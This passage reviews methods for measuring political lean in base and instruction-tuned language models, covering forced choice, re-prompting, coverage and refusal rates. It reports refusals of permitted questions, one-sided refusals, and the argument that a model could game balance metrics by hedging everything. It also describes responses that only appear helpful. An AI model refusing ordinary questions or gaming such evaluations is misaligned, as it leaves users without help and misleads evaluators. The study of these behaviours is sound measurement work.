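Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested whether a model's most probable label matches its written answer. They gave six tuned models 414 opinion questions from American surveys, each with the options in ten orders. A classifier trained on hand-labelled responses identified the option chosen in the text, with 99% accuracy on a test set. They counted a mismatch whenever that option differed from the most probable label.

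The mismatch rate was 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, since a model can give "C" the highest probability of any option and still write a refusal. But many mismatches remained when the model did answer. Even on factual exam questions, the smallest Llama 2 model's most probable label and its written response disagreed in about half of cases.

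Telling the models to begin with a single letter reduced the mismatches between their most probable label and their written answer for most models, but didn't eliminate them. Showing an example of the format could make things worse. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable label was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. For five of the six models, the written answers were less sensitive to the order of the options than the most probable labels were.

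*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two causes of error when a model's answer is read from its first token. The model may begin with a word that is not an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a token that looks like an option but has another role, such as the article "A" at the start of a sentence. The paper proposes writing the beginning of the reply for the model, so that an option label is the natural next token.

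Recent models still have this problem. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Scoring the Wrong Question*) gave models a reading-comprehension question and a short note, and asked how many of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3 4B gave almost all the probability to "A" because it had started answering the reading question instead. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion, but the formula still rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%.

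Across three Qwen3 models, the resulting forecasts scored 0.49 at identifying which questions a reader would get right, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the score rose to 0.62. They recommend reporting the *option mass*, the total probability of the options' first tokens, and treating a median option mass below 0.5 as a warning. Option mass is roughly the equivalent of coverage, which is used for written answers.

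A score can still be useful when the option mass is low. In another test, Guo and colleagues used the probabilities of "True" and "False" to measure whether a model's own answers were correct. The two words together had a median probability of less than one in ten million, but comparing them still separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well, with scores of 0.66 and 0.86 on two sets of questions. Researchers can check this for factual questions, but a political questionnaire has no right answers to check against, so when the option mass is low, they have no easy way to know whether the ratio means anything.

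Option probabilities are also hard to compare between base and tuned models. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that tuned models concentrate their probability on a single survey option. In every model family they could compare, the tuned model did this more than its base model, and the concentration increased with each stage of post-training.

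Suppose that, after the division, a base model gives the left-wing answer 60% and the right-wing answer 40%, while the tuned model gives them 98% and 2%. If the researcher averages the probabilities, the models score −0.20 and −0.96, a gap of −0.76. If the researcher takes the most probable option, both models score −1 and the gap is zero. The −0.76 gap reflects a real change in the probabilities, but calling it a move to the left would be misleading because both models favour the same answer. If most items in a questionnaire lean the same way, concentrating more probability on the favoured answers will by itself make the tuned model look more extreme.

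### A base model that always answered "no"

Base models often give the options so little probability that researchers have to change the prompt. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) began each prompt with 60 questions answered by a member of the Swiss parliament. The model then had to predict the same politician's "yes" or "no" to a further statement, and the researchers divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

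With the examples, both the base and the tuned models put most of their probability on "yes" and "no", so the models could be compared. Without the examples, the two words were usually not among a base model's ten most probable tokens.

But the base version of OLMo 7B, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 models, answered "no" in all 1,222 predictions, which covered seven statements, each predicted for many politicians. The tuned version answered "no" 1,156 times and "yes" 66 times. The Llama 3.1 base models gave both answers often, and OLMo did not always answer "no" when the researchers shortened the list of examples. The long prompt, which had made the answers scorable, therefore seems to have contributed to the nearly uniform "no" answers.

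OLMo's coverage was complete, but it answered "no" regardless of content, rejecting both statements that favoured the free market and statements that favoured redistribution. If four of seven statements were right-wing and three left-wing, answering "no" to all seven would produce a score of (3 − 4) / 7 = −0.14. With four left-wing statements and three right-wing ones, the score would be +0.14. The score of a model that always says "no" therefore depends only on the mix of statements. If a tuned model answered sensibly, part of the gap between its score and the base model's would come from the base model's constant "no".

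A researcher can detect whether a model always answers "no" by including reversed statements. A model with a position on taxes should agree with one of the statements "The rich are too highly taxed" and "The rich are not taxed enough" and disagree with the other. A model that always answers "no" contradicts itself on every pair. Its average score over the pairs is zero, so the researcher also has to count the contradictions to distinguish it from a model with balanced opinions.

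### Does a forced answer reveal a model's values?

The main objection to forced choice is that the chosen side may not be the model's view. Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers are not justified in drawing conclusions about a model from a side it takes only when forced. Neutrality and ambivalence are legitimate positions, and most of the invalid responses they annotated discussed the statement without choosing a side. Forcing a choice replaces such a response with one the model would not normally give. Röttger and colleagues therefore prefer tests that resemble real use and recommend limiting any claim to the setting of the test.

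The title of Röttger and colleagues' paper compares the Political Compass to a spinning arrow, but Rozado replies that forced results are too consistent to be arbitrary. Most of the 24 conversational models in Rozado's study scored left of centre on ten of the eleven tests. When a model retook a test with different introductory and closing phrases, its scores typically varied by about 8% of their average. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites this consistency to justify its use of the Political Compass Test.

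Rozado also repeated the tests without the closing phrase that asks for a choice, while changing two other settings. The average share of invalid responses from conversational models rose from 11% to 20%, but the political results hardly changed. This suggests that the closing phrase did not cause the left-wing lean.

Consistency across retakes is weaker evidence than it seems, because a habit unrelated to politics can also produce it. When Haller and colleagues measured how much scores changed across 50 paraphrases of each statement, the OLMo base model that always said "no" had the most stable scores in the study. Consistency across different tests is more persuasive because the tests use different statements and answer formats. A fixed habit such as always agreeing would be unlikely to produce left-wing results on nearly all of them. The exception was the Nolan Test, which placed most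 models in the centre, and Rozado could not explain why.

Rozado concedes that the objection to forced choice is more valid than the complaint about unstable answers, and recommends studying open-ended responses as well. The two sides disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. Both models that Röttger and colleagues tested with different wordings also stayed on the left, though their exact positions moved considerably. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that these tuned models usually chose the left-wing side when they had to choose. It doesn't show how far left they were, or that they would take that side in an ordinary conversation.

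Forced-choice results can be useful. Some users insist on a one-word answer, and a forced test measures what they would get. Researchers can also reasonably ask which way a model leans when it can't hedge, as long as they describe the result in those terms. Results from the forced dilemmas in Mahajan and colleagues' study suggest that such choices can be related to preferences the model expresses freely.

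Forced choice is much less reliable for comparing a base model with its tuned version. The measured gap depends not only on whether each model is left or right of centre but also on its exact position, which changes with the wording. Rozado's evidence of consistency also comes mainly from conversational models. The five base models were given the same closing phrases, but their scores varied more between retakes, by about 18% of their average, and mostly resembled random answers. If forcing turns a tuned model's hedges into weak preferences and a base model's off-format text into random choices, both models will have full coverage, but their scores will measure different things.

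## Asking again and filling the remaining gaps

A forced-choice prompt changes what the model reads. Re-prompting keeps the question as it was and puts it to the model again in a new conversation, in the hope that the next response will be scorable. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question.
2. Classify the response as an answer or a non-answer.
3. After a non-answer, ask again, up to a limit of k tries in total.
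4. If no try has produced an answer, leave the item blank or insert a randomly chosen option.

Let v be the chance that a single try produces a valid answer. If v is the same every time and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − v)ᵏ, so

chance of an answer within k tries = 1 − (1 − v)ᵏ

Rozado allowed ten tries per item. The base models in that study gave invalid responses 42% of the time, so the chance v of a valid response on a single try was about 0.58, and the chance of at least one in ten tries was 1 − 0.42¹⁰, or 99.98%. With v = 0.02, ten tries would succeed only 18% of the time, and a researcher would need 149 tries for a 95% chance of a valid response. One version of GPT-3.5 had a rate about this low in the unforced test by Röttger and colleagues, where it gave a valid response to only one of 62 statements.

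### Failures that persist

Repeated tries differ because the software that runs a language model draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. Suppose a base model reads a statement and four options, and is about as likely to continue with "2) Disagree" as with another survey question. One failed try then has little effect on the next, and a few repeats will probably produce an answer.

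A tuned model that reliably refuses a question gives nearly all the probability to words that begin a refusal, so it will almost certainly refuse again. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so every repeat should produce the same text.

The average rate of valid answers does not show how those answers are spread across statements. GPT-3.5's one valid answer in 62 could mean that it has a 1.6% chance of answering each statement, or that it always answers one statement and never answers the other 61. With ten tries per statement, it would answer about nine statements at least once in the first case and only one in the second.

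In a recent study, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues submitted the same prompt up to five more times when a model refused a question that came with a user description, or gave no readable rating.

| Model | Refusals on the first try | No usable rating after up to six tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | 0% |

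The two columns are not exactly comparable because the first omits unreadable responses. Still, if every prompt had been refused at the model's first-try rate, six tries would have left far less than 1% of prompts unanswered for each model. For the first three models, many prompts must have had almost no chance of an answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also kept giving overviews without a rating, even in a test that raised the length limit from 15 to 150 tokens.

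Answers recovered by asking again may differ from those a model gives readily. The difference between Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.472 points among the recovered answers, compared with 0.615 overall. This may be partly because Claude refused most often on abortion, so the recovered answers probably covered a different mix of topics. Either way, a researcher can't assume that the answers still missing after six tries would resemble the recovered answers or the ones given readily.

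### Repetition changes the weight of each item

Repeating a question also affects how much it counts. Suppose a questionnaire has two items. A model always answers the first, taking the left-wing side, but answers the second only 10% of the time, taking the right-wing side when it does.

If the researcher asks each item 100 times and leaves out the non-answers, there are 100 left-wing answers and 10 right-wing ones:

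pooled score: (10 − 100) / 110 = −0.82

If the researcher instead asks each item until the model answers, each item contributes one answer:

score after asking until answered: (1 − 1) / 2 = 0.00

With a limit of ten tries, the second item yields an answer 65% of the time. Over 100 rounds of the questionnaire, the score would be about (65 − 100) / 165 = −0.21. The limit can therefore affect the result considerably, though researchers may mention it only in passing in their methods section.

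The score of −0.82 describes the answers users would receive if they asked both questions equally often, while 0.00 describes which side the model takes on each question when it takes one. A researcher who wants the second measure doesn't need to keep asking, because averaging the answers to each question separately and then averaging the two results also gives zero. This works as long as the model has answered every question at least once.

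The difference matters when post-training lowers coverage on some items more than others. Suppose a base model takes the same two sides as the model above but answers both items 60% of the time. Its pooled score is zero. If the model above is its tuned version, the measured gap is −0.82, even though post-training didn't change which side the model takes on either item. Repeating each question until the model answers removes this gap, but it also hides that the tuned model now avoids the second item 90% of the time, since both models end up with full coverage.

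Researchers can also give questions equal weight by keeping one answer for each. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* ran each political test 20 times on GPT-3.5 in May 2023, ignored invalid responses and kept the most frequent option for each question. A question with one valid response therefore counted as much as a question with 20. When two options tied, the study kept the more extreme one, such as "agree" over "somewhat agree". Ties are more likely when there are few valid responses, so this rule could make a model that often declines to answer look more extreme, whereas midpoint coding makes it look less extreme.

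### Blanks and random answers

If the model still hasn't answered after the last try, leaving the item blank has the same effect as excluding the non-answer. Filling in a random answer is closer to scoring the item at the midpoint. If the options are symmetrical around the centre of the scale, random choices average out at the midpoint, but each one adds a left-wing or right-wing answer that the model never gave.

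In the running example, suppose that the base model's 40 off-format responses are sampling failures. On later tries it answers all 40 items, and these answers split as its first 60 did, with 24 left-wing and 16 right-wing. The tuned model's 60 hedges and refusals persist through every try, so the researcher fills them at random, on average with 30 left-wing and 30 right-wing answers. Then

base model: ((24 + 16) − (36 + 24)) / 100 = −0.20

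tuned model: ((12 + 30) − (28 + 30)) / 100 = −0.16

measured gap: −0.16 − (−0.20) = +0.04

The tuned model now appears slightly to the right of the base model. If the researcher had left the 60 items blank, the tuned model would have scored −0.40 and the gap would have been −0.20. The researcher would describe the method as re-prompting in either case, since only the last step differs.

Random filling also makes a single result unreliable. With 60 random answers, the tuned model's score has a standard deviation of about 0.08 from the filling alone, so it would usually fall between −0.31 and −0.01. Averaging over many fills reduces this noise. A researcher who controls the scoring can avoid it by entering the midpoint instead, although the objections to midpoint coding remain. Random fills also look like any other answers, so later readers can't tell them apart unless the researcher has marked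 the fills.

### Rozado's 2024 comparison

Rozado's study is the best-known comparison of base and tuned models that used both repeated asking and random filling. The 24 conversational models took each of 11 political tests ten times, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. The five base models came from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. If ten tries at an item produced no valid answer, Rozado left it blank in the eight tests that accept blanks and inserted a random answer in the other three.

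For the conversational models, Rozado used random answers for 105 of 96,240 items, or about 0.1%, which is too few to explain their left-wing scores. This count excludes persistent non-answers in the other eight tests, which were left blank, and those from the base models, for which gaps were a greater concern.

Rozado calculated the invalid rates, 11% for the conversational models and 42% for the base models, as invalid responses divided by all responses. If the totals include repeated tries, as this definition suggests, the rates don't show how many items stayed unanswered. If every try at every item had a 42% chance of being invalid, about 0.02% of the items would stay unanswered after ten tries. But a model could answer 93 of 100 items on the first try and fail all ten tries on the other seven. It would then produce 93 valid and 70 invalid responses, a rate of 43%, and leave 7% of the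 items unanswered.

The rerun without the closing phrase suggests that the base models' failures clustered on particular items. In it, Rozado also lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 and raised the length limit from 100 to 300 tokens. The invalid rate rose to 60% for the base models and 20% for the conversational models. Rozado attributes the rise to the missing phrase, which is plausible, but the design can't separate its effect from those of the other two changes.

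The base models then had trouble finishing the tests. If every item had a 40% chance of getting a valid answer on each try, all ten tries would fail on only about 0.6% of items, or two or three of the 401. If the rerun also had a limit of ten tries, some items must have had a much lower chance than others. The lower temperature may have contributed, because it makes repeated tries more alike.

On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to +10, the conversational models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. The base models scored close to zero, nearly indistinguishable from random answers. The difference would suggest that post-training moves a model about four points to the left, but Rozado does not draw this conclusion because the base-model results were inconclusive.

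Repeating an item until the judge accepts a response can make false scores more common. Suppose a model never answers an item and the judge mistakes 3% of its non-answers for answers. The chance of a false score is 3% with one try and 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, with up to ten. A non-answer misread as an answer is scored immediately, while the opposite error only leads to another try. A completed questionnaire from a base model that often produces incoherent text may therefore contain many scores that don't correspond to any answer.

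### How noise can look like moderation

Random answers pull a model's average towards the centre, as a judge's errors can. If a share r of its recorded answers are random and the rest have an average of S, the expected score is

measured score = (1 − r)S

In the running example, the given answers average −0.20 for the base model and −0.40 for the tuned one. If half of the base model's answers are random and none of the tuned model's are, the other half must also average −0.40. Post-training would then have made the answers less random without moving the non-random ones to the left.

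Repeating the whole questionnaire can help to detect this. A model with balanced but stable opinions gives the same answer to the same item each time, while a model that picks at random between two sides agrees with itself only half the time. If every answer that isn't random is the same in both runs, the expected agreement between them is

agreement = (1 + (1 − r)²) / 2

For r = 0.5, the agreement is 62.5%. A researcher who finds this level of agreement can use it to estimate r, then divide the measured score by 1 − r, which turns −0.20 into −0.40. The correction is rough because it magnifies any other error in the score, and because base models may have tendencies, such as always answering "no", that are neither random nor political. But it distinguishes a centrist score based on stable answers from one produced mostly by noise.

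Measuring political lean without a questionnaire provides another check. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied four methods to 20 conversational models and six base models:

| Method | What Rozado measured | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with politicians' language | Use of two-word terms favoured by Democrats or Republicans in the US Congress | Slight left lean |
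| Policy recommendations | Political side of proposals on topics such as housing and immigration | Mostly left, generally less so than conversational models |
| Attitude to public figures | Positive or negative tone towards 290 politicians, judges and journalists | Slight left lean |
| Three political tests | Answers to fixed options | Close to the centre |

For the tests, Rozado gave the base models a long prompt with neutral example questions and answers, to show them that the task was to answer. They still scored close to the centre. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers may have added noise that hid the slight lean the other methods found. If so, the tests overestimate the shift that post-training causes.

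The lean itself is uncertain. Rozado notes that terms favoured by Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday language than terms favoured by Republicans. A base model that reproduces everyday language would then appear to lean left on the first method. That objection doesn't apply to the policy recommendations or the tone towards public figures, but both depend on labels from a single judge model, GPT-4o mini.

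On a combined index of the four methods, every base model was less biased than the least biased conversational model. This fits the view that post-training strengthens an existing lean. Rozado also suggests that post-training may be politically neutral and that incoherent text may weaken the measured lean of base models on all four methods. Agreement between methods would not rule this out.

### Pressing for an answer in the same conversation

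A researcher can also reply to a non-answer and ask for a clearer response. Unlike in a fresh repeat, the model is then answering a different prompt, which includes its earlier response and the user's reaction to it.

Timoneda's scripted users asked again twice in every conversation, whatever the assistant had said. In the conversations about Catalonia, the user first asked whether it should be an independent country, then sent two follow-ups that favoured neither side. In the first, the user said they weren't looking for a debate and just wanted to know. In the second, they asked for a direct answer, without different points of view, to help them form an opinion.

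The table gives the share of responses that took a position in conversations where the user had first talked about the issue. The last column, calculated from the formula at the start of this section, shows how often at least one of three fresh conversations would have produced an answer if each were as likely to produce one as the first question was.

| Assistant | First question | After one press | After two presses | Three fresh tries (calculated) |
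|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19% | 95% | 97% | 47% |
| Grok | 9% | 32% | 50% | 25% |
| Mistral | 1% | 13% | 61% | 3% |

Pressing produced far more answers than the formula predicts for repeating the question, and the predicted figures would be even lower if the chance of an answer varied between conversations. One short message was usually enough to get an answer, so DeepSeek's initial reluctance was not a settled refusal to discuss Catalan independence. But the effect depended on the earlier conversation. When the user had revealed nothing beforehand, DeepSeek answered none of the first questions and took a position in only 26% of its responses across all three turns.

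Pressing can also change the position itself. Grok's answers on climate change moved towards the scientific consensus by an average of 0.85 points per press on the ten-point scale, and missing answers can't explain this because it refused none of the questions. On the scale for Catalonia, 0 is the position most opposed to independence. Grok's answers to strong opponents of independence averaged 2.80 at the first question and 1.23 after the second press. That change is harder to interpret because only five of the first responses took a position, compared with 45 after the second press.

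A base model cannot be pressed for an answer in the same way. The researcher would have to write a transcript in which a user asks a question, gets an unhelpful reply and complains, and then have the model continue it. The continuation might be an answer, but it would depend on how people in such transcripts usually react. If a study presses its tuned model with follow-up messages but only resamples its base model, the measured difference between the two includes the effect of those messages.

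Pressing also tends to shorten the answers, which can cause scoring errors. After the second press in Timoneda's conversations about Nazism, 85% of the answers had five words or fewer, and most were just "Yes". The user had asked whether Nazism was evil, so "Yes" was a complete condemnation. But the judge models received each answer without the conversation, and in many cases one scored it 5 and the other 0, on a scale where 10 is the strongest condemnation. Gemma's average after the second press was 5.26, which made it look far less willing to condemn Nazism under pressure. When Timoneda scored the short answers in context, the average was 10.

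## Reporting non-answers as a separate result

Leaving non-answers out, scoring them, forcing a choice and asking again all lead to one average per model. Researchers can instead publish two results: how often the model takes a position, and which side it takes when it does. The first is coverage, c, and the second is the average of the given answers, A. In the running example they are:

| | Base model | Tuned model | Difference |
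|---|---|---|---|
| How often it takes a position (c) | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Average position when it does (A) | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The two-part report gives the existing score that leaves out non-answers (second row) and adds the share of the model's output that this score describes (first row). On a scale from −1 to +1, midpoint coding multiplies the two rows, and readers can't recover them from the product. A score of −0.16 could come from a model that answers 40% of the time and averages −0.40 when it does, or from one that always answers and averages −0.16.

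Reporting the results separately also gives each its own margin of error. If the responses are independent, the 20-point fall in coverage has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference of −0.20 in average position has a standard error of about 0.19. The data are therefore good evidence that post-training made the model take sides less often, but only weak evidence that it moved the answers to the left.

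### A table of response shares

Coverage still puts all non-answers together. A fuller report gives the share of every type of response:

| Response | Base model | Tuned model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing answer | 36% | 28% | −8 |
| Right-wing answer | 24% | 12% | −12 |
| Hedge | 0% | 40% | +40 |
| Refusal | 0% | 20% | +20 |
| Off-format response | 40% | 0% | −40 |

The largest changes are all in the last three rows, which an average of the given answers excludes. Post-training reduced answers on both sides, added refusals, and replaced off-format text with hedges.

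Readers can also use the table to apply a scoring rule of their own. Let L and R be the shares of left-wing and right-wing answers, and let K be the share of non-answers that the reader wants to count as neutral. The score is then

S = (R − L) / (R + L + K)

A reader who wants to leave out all non-answers can set K to zero, and one who prefers midpoint coding can set it to the total number of non-answers. Counting only hedges as neutral, for example, again gives −0.20 for both models. Readers who disagree with the researcher's rule can therefore check whether it changes the result. They can't work out what a forced choice or asking again would show, because both require new responses.

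A study that asks each question many times should also report these shares for each question or topic, since the overall rates don't show whether the refusals are spread evenly or fall on the same few questions.

### Counting refusals by topic, model and language

In *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) reported refusals in this more detailed way. They collected 699 statements in five languages from sources such as governments, civil-rights groups and news agencies, and asked five chat models whether each statement was true. They also tested the non-English statements in translation. A judge model either rated the agreement in each response from 1 to 5 or labelled the response a refusal, which it did 351 times.

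The researchers published the number of refusals for each topic. The other two columns below are calculations from the number of statements in the dataset:

| Topic | Refusals | Responses | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQI rights | 110 | 1,870 | 5.9% |
| Social welfare | 99 | 1,905 | 5.2% |
| Immigration | 75 | 1,220 | 6.1% |
| Disability rights | 64 | 1,100 | 5.8% |
| Surrogacy | 3 | 195 | 1.5% |

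Pistilli and colleagues concluded from the number of refusals that LGBTQI rights and immigration were the more sensitive topics. The refusal rates hardly support this, since four of the five topics are within a percentage point of one another. LGBTQI rights had the most refusals largely because the dataset has many statements about them.

Refusal rates varied much more between models than between topics. Each model gave 1,258 responses. Qwen1.5 32B refused in 257 of its responses (20%) and Command-R in 8 (0.6%), though Command-R's low figure calls for some caution because it was also the judge. Qwen produced nearly three-quarters of all the refusals, so the rates by topic mostly reflect that one model.

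Language also affected how often the models refused. They refused 77 times when they received the German statements in English translation and 29 times when they received them in German. Each version produced 915 responses to the same statements, so the topics can't explain the difference.

A refusal rate also depends on the rest of the prompt. In Barmettler's study of Swiss referendums, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused to vote when it had only a short German summary. Its refusal rate was 13% with full background information and 54% in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. A refusal rate for Gemini is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompt.

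### When a model refuses only one of two mirrored questions

A refusal can be politically one-sided even though it contains no answer. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with pairs of prompts about invented violations of international law. In one pair, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill Ukrainian civilians in one version, and the roles are reversed in the other. The model has to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one of the countries.

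A judge model scored how differently the tested model treated the two countries, from 0 (no difference) to 15. It also recorded whether each response refused the task or rejected the premise, for instance by calling the events factually wrong. Refusing or rejecting the premise counted as unequal treatment only if it happened in one version and not the other.

The table gives results for four of the seven models, on countries in conflict or political tension. The third column, the share of pairs in which both responses are refusals, is calculated as r − o/2, where r is the share of responses that are refusals and o is the share of pairs with exactly one refusal.

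| Model | Responses refused | Pairs with one refusal | Pairs with two refusals | Disparity score, all pairs | Disparity score, pairs without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 19% | 2.87 | 2.98 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 16% | 4.95 | 4.56 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 13% | 4.96 | 3.56 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1% | 2.95 | 2.97 |

The first three models refuse about equally often, but Qwen3.5-122B refuses only one version of a pair almost five times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. Leaving out the pairs that contain a refusal lowers Qwen's disparity score by 1.40. The last column also leaves out partial refusals, which are common for Qwen. GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest disparity score of all seven models, partly because it often refuses both versions, which treats the two countries equally but gives the user no analysis of either.

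A one-sided refusal may have a cause other than a preference for one country. Abboud and colleagues suggest that one version may be implausible given the model's information about the two countries, so the model corrects the premise or declines. Telling the models to accept the stated facts reduced the disparity for MiniMax and both Qwen models. If this explanation is right, users would still receive unequal treatment, but it would need a different remedy than a preference would.

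The same design would suit a value questionnaire. A researcher could ask about "The rich are too highly taxed" and "The rich are not taxed enough" and record which the model refuses. Refusing both suggests that it avoids the topic. If it regularly refuses only one, the refusals are evidence of a slant.

### Refusals in developers' own evaluations

In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company that develops the Claude models tested six chatbots with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides. The requests included persuasive essays, jokes and questions about evidence. A judge model gave three separate results:

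- *Even-handedness* is the share of pairs in which the model helps both sides with similar depth and quality.
- *Opposing perspectives* is the share of responses that acknowledge counterarguments.
- *Refusals* is the share of responses in which the model declines to help or answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally even-handed, at 95% and 94%, but Opus acknowledged opposing views more often (46% compared with 35%). Llama 4 was the least even-handed model, at 66%, and also refused most often, at 9%.

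Anthropic has continued to publish the three results separately. In May 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives a refusal rate of 2.1%, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5, and even-handedness of 98.3%, up from 94.9%. These figures are for the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. Anthropic also publishes results with its usual system prompt, which is useful because such instructions can change how often a model hedges.

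Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, applied Anthropic's three measures to several companies' models in May 2026:

| Model | Refusals | Opposing perspectives | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 30% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 37% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 27% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 37% | 90% |

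The columns for even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals cannot substitute for one another. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score almost the same on even-handedness and opposing perspectives, but Gemini refuses eight times as often. Gemini and DeepSeek refuse about equally often, but their even-handedness scores differ by nine points.

Phan and colleagues also developed two measures that use paired topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. *Sentiment consistency* is high when a model's tone and framing are similar for both topics. *Helpfulness consistency* is high when its responses to both are direct and substantial. A model that hedges everything can score well on sentiment consistency but not on helpfulness consistency.

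Giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness raised its sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that the instructions had no effect, although they made many fully helpful responses only partly helpful.

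Reporting non-answers separately matters for training as well as for measurement. Phan and colleagues argue that training for sentiment consistency alone would teach a model to hedge and refuse, because doing so on every question is an easy way to look balanced. Training a model to score near zero under midpoint coding would create the same incentive, because a model that refused every question would score exactly zero.

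OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores responses to about 500 questions on five kinds of bias. One is declining to engage with a political question without a valid reason under OpenAI's rules for its models. The others are dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, covering an issue one-sidedly, and presenting political opinions as the model's own. The judge model also combines the five into one final score. Readers can't tell from that score whether a model lost points for refusing or for giving its opinion, but OpenAI also examined the five separately, and unjustified refusals were rare.

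Under these rules, a chatbot that gives its own opinion on taxing the rich counts as biased. A value questionnaire scores only responses that give such an opinion. Anthropic has likewise trained Claude to discuss controversial issues without taking sides, while counting a refusal to engage as a failure. A model can therefore have a low refusal rate in a developer's evaluation and very low coverage on a questionnaire, because a balanced discussion counts as a success in the first and a non-answer in the second.

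Even with separate measures, a judge has to decide what counts as engaging. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as an alternative judge, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them only appeared helpful and did not do what the user had asked. The two judges' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4.

### Why the base and tuned rates are hard to compare

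Even when coverage is reported, the tuned model's average of −0.40 describes only the 40 responses that took a side, and these may differ from the rest. Abboud and colleagues make the same point about their disparity scores that exclude refusals. Each model's score is based on a different set of pairs, so they recommend using it to compare a model with itself, not with other models.

The non-answer rates have a different problem, which is that they count different behaviour in each model. In the running example, the base model's 40% is text that doesn't address the question, usually because the model failed to recognise the task. The tuned model's 60% is replies that discuss the question or decline it, probably because its developer trained it to respond that way. The 20-point difference therefore doesn't show that post-training made the model moderately more reluctant to answer.

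Splitting coverage into two factors makes the difference visible. Let t be the share of responses that reply to the question at all, whether with an answer, a hedge or a refusal. Let p be the share of those replies that take a side. Then

c = t × p

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the question (t) | 60% | 100% |
| Takes a side when it replies (p) | 100% | 40% |
| Coverage (c) | 60% | 40% |

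The 20-point fall in coverage combines a large improvement in following the task with an even larger drop in willingness to take sides. A study of post-training should report both changes. Separating them requires reliable labels, though, and a base model's occasional refusals may only imitate an assistant in its training data.

Sometimes a study doesn't use the same answer categories for the two models it compares. Pistilli and colleagues tested the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B. For the base model, they compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after six versions of each question, three asking whether a statement was right and three asking whether it was wrong. They recorded "neutral" when neither agreement nor disagreement had a majority. For the chat model, they classified its written responses.

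The base model could not refuse under this method, because the researchers looked only at "yes" and "no". If it had always favoured "yes", it would have agreed three times and disagreed three times, and the result would have been "neutral". The chat model received fewer neutral ratings, but either post-training or the change of method could explain this. A table of shares should list the base model's refusals as "not measured" instead of 0%.

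### Is declining itself a value?

Some researchers treat refusals as a separate result. Bruinsma and colleagues kept them in their analysis of how far models cooperate with requests, as "substantively meaningful observations". Timoneda estimated how the chance of a refusal changed with the user's political identity, separately from the positions in the answers. Separate estimates can reveal that an assistant withholds its views from one political side more often, even if it states the same views to both when it answers.

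*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears (2026)* mainly studies refusal. It compares how often models refuse political requests and non-political requests of similar severity, to separate political caution from general caution. It also reports that three models refused 127 of 618 requests (20.6%) that they had labelled as non-mobilising. This estimate is provisional because the labels came from a Chinese version of the test and the refusals from an English one.

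Such behaviour arguably reflects a value, because someone has to decide which questions an assistant should not answer. In one of the traits Anthropic has used in training, Claude says it isn't "my place to offer an opinion" on issues such as abortion and gun control. That is a position on the role AI should play in politics, and people can reasonably disagree with it. Pistilli and colleagues similarly interpret differences in refusals as signs of what developers and their data workers in different cultures consider appropriate to discuss.

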